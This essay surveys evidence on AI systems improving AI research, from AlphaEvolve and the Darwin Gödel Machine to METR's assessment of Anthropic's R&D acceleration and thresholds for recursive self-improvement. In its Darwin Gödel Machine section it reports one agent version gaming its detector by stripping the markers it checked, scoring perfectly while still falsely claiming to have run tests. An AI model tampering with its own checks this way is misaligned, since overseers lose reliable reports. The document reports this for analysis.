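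AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the best earlier method, from 1969. In DeepMind's first test on more than 50 mathematical problems, it matched the best known answer in about 75 percent of cases and beat it in about 20 percent. So most searches got no further than people already had, although for some problems the known answer may be the best possible.

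It also made a routine used in training Gemini 23 percent faster. Gemini is the language model that writes AlphaEvolve's candidates, so AlphaEvolve sped up the training of its own successor. But Gemini's total training time fell by only 1 percent. The routine must therefore have taken up about 5 percent of the training time, so even an infinitely fast version would have saved no more than that. DeepMind called such gains moderate and said that one cycle of this larger loop took months.

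Gemini's weights and the evaluator stayed fixed during a search. Running the evaluator took little compute, but writing it could take a lot of work. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes experts who worked with AlphaEvolve for many months before they found the constraints and scoring rules that led it to valid solutions. Any mistake in a scoring rule will lead the search to answers that score well because of the mistake, and people often notice it only when they see a high-scoring answer that makes no sense.

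AlphaEvolve's method is easy to copy. *CodeEvolve* (2025) presents a similar open-source system that matched or beat AlphaEvolve's reported results on five of nine benchmarks.

### Agents that rewrite their own code

The Darwin Gödel Machine, the coding agent described in *Darwin Godel Machine* (2025), is closer to the popular idea of a self-improving program than AlphaEvolve, which doesn't edit itself. The agent edits the harness around its language model, tests each new version on programming problems and keeps the working versions in an archive, from which it picks the parents of later versions.

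After 80 rounds, the system's success rate had risen from 20 to 50 percent on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real bug reports, and from 14 to 31 percent on a benchmark that covers several programming languages. The changes were ones a programmer might have suggested, such as improving the tools for viewing and editing files, and making several attempts at a problem before choosing one.

In the study, progress tapered off earlier when the original agent did all the editing, so that better agents didn't become better editors. This is some evidence that the improvement was recursive, with each gain helping to produce later ones. The agent also improved much less when the researchers removed the archive and made each version build on the one before. Some ancestors of the best agent had scored worse than their parents, so a search that accepted only immediate improvements would have missed it. This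 is what one would expect on a rugged landscape, where the path to a better design can pass through worse ones, and the archive is an easy way to keep those worse designs available to build on.

The underlying model's weights, the benchmarks and the procedure for choosing parents all stayed fixed. Those limits matter because most of the progress on SWE-bench since then has come from better models. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, models' scores on the benchmark rose from the low single digits to nearly perfect within two years.

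One run also showed why an agent must not be able to tamper with the test that scores it. The researchers asked the system to stop its model from falsely claiming to have run tests. One version got a perfect score by removing the markers that the detector looked for, and it kept making false claims.

Later systems changed how they search for improvements. According to the survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), the Huxley-Gödel Machine evaluates an agent by all its descendants, since an agent that scores well now may be a poor starting point for further improvement. Live-SWE-Agent builds new tools for itself while working on a problem.

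*Harness Evolution Hits a Ceiling* (2026) gives the clearest round-by-round record. A model with four billion weights worked on 48 tasks while its harness evolved for 13 rounds, with two changes proposed per round. The score rose from 0.156 to 0.204, 0.221 and 0.225 in the first three rounds, and the next two rounds produced no changes worth keeping. Each score is an average over 192 attempts, so its random error could be as much as 0.03, and the third gain, of 0.004, may not be real.

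Progress then resumed. Three later changes to the agent's tools were among the most valuable, and the score at one point reached 0.305, although the same harness scored only 0.269 when the researchers gave the model a longer context window (the amount of text it can take in at once). The system kept ten of the 26 proposed changes. The pattern looks more like Yudkowsky's bursts than a smooth decline. But the model's weights were fixed, and a better harness can improve a small model's performance only so far. The obvious next step is to train the weights, which the paper's subtitle, *When Weight Training Should Begin*, refers to.

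### Training a 30-billion-parameter model

Shi, He and colleagues (2026) took that step with a much larger model in *A-Evolve-Training*. Their system at Amazon post-trained an NVIDIA model with 30 billion weights to do well in a public competition on logic puzzles. Post-training is the additional training a model receives after it has learned to predict text. In each round, eight identical coding agents worked separately. One reran the standard recipe to measure random variation, and the other seven each explored a different type of change to the data or the training method. Another agent read the results and wrote the instructions for the next round.

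| Round | Internal test | Public leaderboard |
|---|---|---|
| Starting recipe | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| 2 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| 3 | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| 4 | 0.89 | 0.86 |

The best human entry scored 0.87, and the system ranked eighth out of about 4,000. Its leaderboard score rose by two points in each of the first two rounds and one point in each of the last two. These gains suggest diminishing returns, but four rounds of scores rounded to two decimals are too little data to fit a curve.

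In round 3, the agents found ways to raise the internal score on equation puzzles from about 0.65 to as much as 0.82. This pushed the overall internal score to a record, but the leaderboard score hardly changed. The system detected the mismatch, and its next instructions were to try changes that might lower the internal score but raise the leaderboard score. Shi and colleagues regard this as a discovery about the search itself. It is an impressive result, but it relied on a permanent rule, written by people, that the leaderboard was the authority whenever the two scores disagreed. Without a trustworthy outside score, the system would have had no basis for questioning its record internal score.

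Because the agents also used the leaderboard to guide their search, 0.86 probably slightly overstates how good the final model is. Shi and colleagues ran the campaign only once, with one base model and one benchmark. They also ran the system on models with 120 billion and 550 billion weights, but had no human results for comparison.

They kept many things fixed besides the test. Every round started from the same training code, which people had checked, and the agents carried no memory from one round to the next. An earlier design had given agents specialized roles and let them build on each other's unfinished work, like a human team. It failed because unnoticed variations piled up until nobody could tell which change had helped. This is the interdependence problem from McNerney's model, and the solution was similar to modularity, since each agent changed one kind of thing while the rest stayed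 constant.

That fix also means the loop wasn't recursive. The model being trained was never used as one of the research agents, so improving it in round 2 didn't speed up round 3. The experiment shows that agents can do a research team's work on a model of useful size, where feedback takes hours or days instead of minutes.

### Anthropic's figures

AI companies come closer to true recursion, since their staff use each new model to help build the next. But their data are harder to interpret because the models, staff and number of chips all change at once.

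By May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code that Anthropic merged, up from the low single digits before February 2025. Anthropic also reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, though it says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain.

There are several reasons for that. A program can be longer without being better. Writing code is also only part of research, and people still have to decide what to build and check the result. Engineers also do the most valuable work first, so the extra code they write when coding becomes easier is worth less on average. For example, Claude shipped more than 800 fixes in April 2026 that made one class of errors a thousand times rarer. The engineer in charge thought this would have taken a person four years. But Anthropic would probably never have assigned an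 engineer to it for that long, so the fixes were worth less to the company than four years of its engineers' usual work.

If research output grows as the cube root of the amount of code, with everything else the same, eight times as much code gives twice as much research. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, tried several standard economic models and found a gain per researcher of more than twofold in all of them. He assumes that a line of code is as good and as concise as it was before 2025, which is the assumption most in doubt. He notes that others at METR disagree with his conclusion.

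People's own estimates of how much AI helps them can be wrong. In Anthropic's March 2026 poll of 130 research staff, the median answer was that AI made them about four times as productive, but the company expected the true figure to be somewhat lower. In a METR experiment from early 2025, AI tools made experienced programmers about 20 percent slower, although the programmers believed the tools had made them faster. METR tried to repeat the experiment with newer tools, but many developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. Those who gain the most from AI were probably the most likely to refuse, which would make the new data understate its benefits.

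Anthropic's test on training code avoids some of these difficulties. Each new model gets the same code for training a small AI model and has to make it run as fast as possible while passing the same checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged a speedup of about three times in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speedup.

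The speedup rose from threefold to 52-fold in 11 months, doubling about every 2.7 months with no sign of slowing. But the models all started from the same slow code and didn't build on each other's results, so the gains didn't compound. Anthropic warns that the speedup depends on how much room for improvement the starting code left, and that it shouldn't be read as a speedup of real training. AlphaEvolve's 23 percent gain suggests that code already tuned by experts leaves far less room.

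In April 2026 Anthropic also had a team of Claude agents research how well a weak model can supervise the training of a stronger one. The score measured how much of the performance gap they closed between the weak supervisor and the strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23 percent of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97 percent in 800 hours of combined work, at a cost of about $18,000, or $22.50 an hour. They designed all the experiments, but people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rule. The method didn't transfer cleanly to full-size models, the same weakness A-Evolve-Training had to deal with in its third round.

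### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The best outside evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on November 5. METR's researchers examined Anthropic's internal data from August 12 to October 29, 2026, including benchmark results for unreleased models, figures on computing and algorithmic efficiency, and internal surveys. They also interviewed about 15 staff members.

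METR concludes that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. On Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, the rate of improvement rose 1.9-fold, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR is less certain overall than that interval implies, and its researchers wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

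It is harder to determine how much of this comes from AI. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's very uncertain estimate that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the increase. On that estimate, if the pace doubled, it would have risen to only 1.2 times its earlier level without AI, so AI makes progress about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. In informal polls, staff who use the most capable internal model estimated a much larger productivity gain, around 12-fold, but METR treats this as very weak evidence.

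METR is confident that the acceleration didn't come from faster growth in training compute. Naam reports in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of it. The two claims are partly compatible, because a company can also spend more on experiments and staff. Naam adds that Anthropic was partly catching up with its rivals, which is easier than advancing the frontier. METR acknowledges that progress in the comparison period may have been unusually slow, and that the index may exaggerate the gain because it covers tasks that are easy to check.

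Outsiders can't settle this because Anthropic, which had the right to redact the report, removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The company said it wanted to avoid helping other developers go faster. In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), its co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. METR could compare Anthropic's public statements with the private data, and it found that the company's public risk report from August had understated the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

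METR's most relevant finding for the complexity argument is that it saw no significant bottleneck in algorithms, chips or data that would stop progress within 12 months. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz says that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away, although he accepts that bottlenecks could still appear. METR was more cautious and isn't confident in its view of the bottlenecks, which changed several times as more data came in.

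### Time horizons and everyday tasks

METR also measures publicly available models, using the method described in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. The researchers estimate how long a human expert needs for each task, then fit a curve that predicts a model's chance of success from that time. The model's time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts a 50 percent chance of success.

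*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found that time horizons now double about every 3.6 months, or grow tenfold per year. They previously doubled every seven months. The best public models reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, up from about an hour in March 2025. Epoch AI also found an acceleration in three of the four measures of capability it examined.

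Small gains in reliability can lengthen the horizon a great deal, so a tenfold longer horizon doesn't mean ten times as much research. The benchmark's tasks are also tidier than ordinary work. Naam compared the benchmark with data from inside AI companies, using the length of task that a model completes 80 percent of the time. He puts that length at about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, whose figure he adjusted upward for tasks that may have been ambiguous or impossible. Extrapolating from the benchmark would give six to nine hours.

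Part of the difference arises because METR's times are for skilled programmers who don't know the code, while the company's own experts may need only a tenth as long. Naam's choice of an 80 percent success rate also shortens the horizons. At 50 percent, OpenAI's figures look much better. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports that in October 2026 agents completed 46 percent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13 to 35 percent.

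Naam argues that the gap between benchmarks and real work is growing, because the 80 percent horizon at OpenAI rose much more slowly from June to October than the benchmark trend. But as models improve, researchers may give them vaguer or harder tasks of the same length, which would hide some of the progress. OpenAI warns that changes in what people delegate also affect its figures.

### Tests of research judgment

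In all these tasks, somebody else chose the goal. In research, AI has done worst at choosing the goal and at recognizing a good answer when no test exists.

In the "shadow evaluations" of 2026, AI agents wrote two machine-learning papers that shadowed the work of human researchers, who judged the results and rejected both. Two papers are too few to estimate a failure rate, but agents close to replacing researchers should have had a reasonable chance of getting at least one accepted.

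METR's November update included similar tasks. Models had to design new tests of AI ability, and METR's staff considered none of these tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

TASTE, a benchmark by Baig, Joren and Benton (August 2026), tests whether models can judge research proposals. In each of its 92 questions, the model picks the better of two proposals for AI safety research. The best model agreed with the experts' verdict 60 percent of the time, compared with an estimated 77 percent for people and 50 percent for guessing. In November Sarah Wang reran the test on three newer models. Two scored near chance, and the third, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored below it.

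With only 92 questions, a model's score has a margin of error of about ten points. The first result of 60 percent was therefore barely distinguishable from guessing, and the rerun doesn't prove that newer models are worse. But if judgment had improved as quickly as coding over those months, at least one of the three should have scored clearly above 60 percent. Experts also disagree, as the human figure of 77 percent shows, so even a perfect judge might not score 100 percent.

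*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues, August 2026) had the opposite result. AI agents working as alignment researchers at Anthropic tried to reduce ten kinds of bad behavior in small open models, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The agents reduced all ten, and their best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers. Each failure came with a measurement, so the agents could try an idea and see whether it worked, whereas on TASTE a model has to judge an idea without trying it.

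### Whether success depends on cheap scoring

The complexity argument predicts this difference. If gains in code don't carry over to the parts of research that no machine can score, self-improvement will still depend on people. Most of the evidence fits this prediction. AI did best on matrix multiplication, training code and measurable misbehavior, and worst on papers, new evaluations and research proposals. Mathematics fits too, because a proof can be checked even if the idea behind it is new, as with Claude's 3SUM algorithm.

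OpenAI's breakdown by type of work fits less well. Agents succeeded on 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25 percent of those that involved writing code to run models for users. Such code should be easy to test, because one can measure its speed and compare its output. TechRadar's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* gives a success rate of 69 percent for communication tasks, which have no obvious test. Some of the difference may come from how hard the tasks were and how strictly OpenAI judged them. Still, an easy test is clearly not enough by itself for agents to succeed. Code for running models has many parts that depend on each other, so the interdependence discussed in the last few sections may matter as much as ease of testing.

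It's also unclear whether poor judgment is a lasting limit or whether good judgment develops later than other skills. Anthropic's evidence for improvement comes from 129 moments it picked from real research sessions because the researcher had taken a wrong turn. Claude saw only the work up to that point and proposed a next step. Another copy of Claude, which knew how the session had ended, compared that proposal with the researcher's choice. The best model won 51 percent of these comparisons in November 2025 and 64 percent in April 2026. But on 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, the models won only about 20 percent of the time. The copy of Claude that judged the comparisons may also have favored suggestions like its own.

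There are small signs that AI is starting to contribute research ideas at OpenAI. For GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, researchers credited people with every core idea they named. For GPT-6.2 Astra, two months later, pretraining researchers said they had developed some ideas in conversation with OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. According to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026), one of them credited Codex with key insights, and another said his idea worked well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers in post-training and safety monitoring still credited people with all the ideas.

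Judgment is therefore improving on some measures, but there is no good evidence that it is catching up with coding. An AI agent can partly make up for poor judgment by testing 50 ideas where a good researcher would test five, if each test takes little time and compute. That works for speeding up a small training program, but not for a change whose benefit appears only in a training run lasting months.

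### Faster progress and a loop that sustains itself

Research that goes twice as fast can still depend entirely on people and new chips. If AI doubled the pace of progress once and never increased it again, capability would rise along a steeper but straight line. In a self-sustaining loop, each improvement speeds up research enough to keep the next one coming at the same pace, without more people or chips. No company has tested whether progress would continue this way, since they are all hiring and buying chips as fast as they can.

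Cunningham and colleagues put the threshold for a self-sustaining loop at a 15 percent gain in research productivity for each point on the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR's figures allow a rough comparison. If AI made Anthropic's research 1.7 times as productive over the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8, the gain was a little over 3 percent per point. The loop would then have to be four to five times stronger to sustain itself, which is close to the lower end of Naam's estimate of five to ten times.

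The calculation could be wrong in either direction. Anthropic's strongest internal models are more than 16 points ahead of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which would make the gain per point smaller. But part of the progress METR measured came from more chips, which AI assistance didn't speed up, so AI must have sped up the rest by more than 1.7 times. This average, too, may hide a recent rise.

OpenAI's progress gives less support to the idea of a rapid takeoff. According to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news report, OpenAI's internal version of the index has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, only 17 percent faster than Epoch's estimate of 14 points a year for the frontier since late 2024. Over five months of 2026, agent work per OpenAI researcher grew 11-fold, to 5.7 eight-hour days per calendar day. Much of that work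 went into models that nobody outside OpenAI has measured yet, so the effect may not appear until 2027.

For now, people take part in every cycle of the improvement loop. At Anthropic, human code review became a bottleneck once Claude was writing most of the code, so the company had another copy of Claude check every change. It estimates that this check would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website. Handing the rest of the review to Claude would speed up the loop, but errors that both copies miss would then go into the next model.
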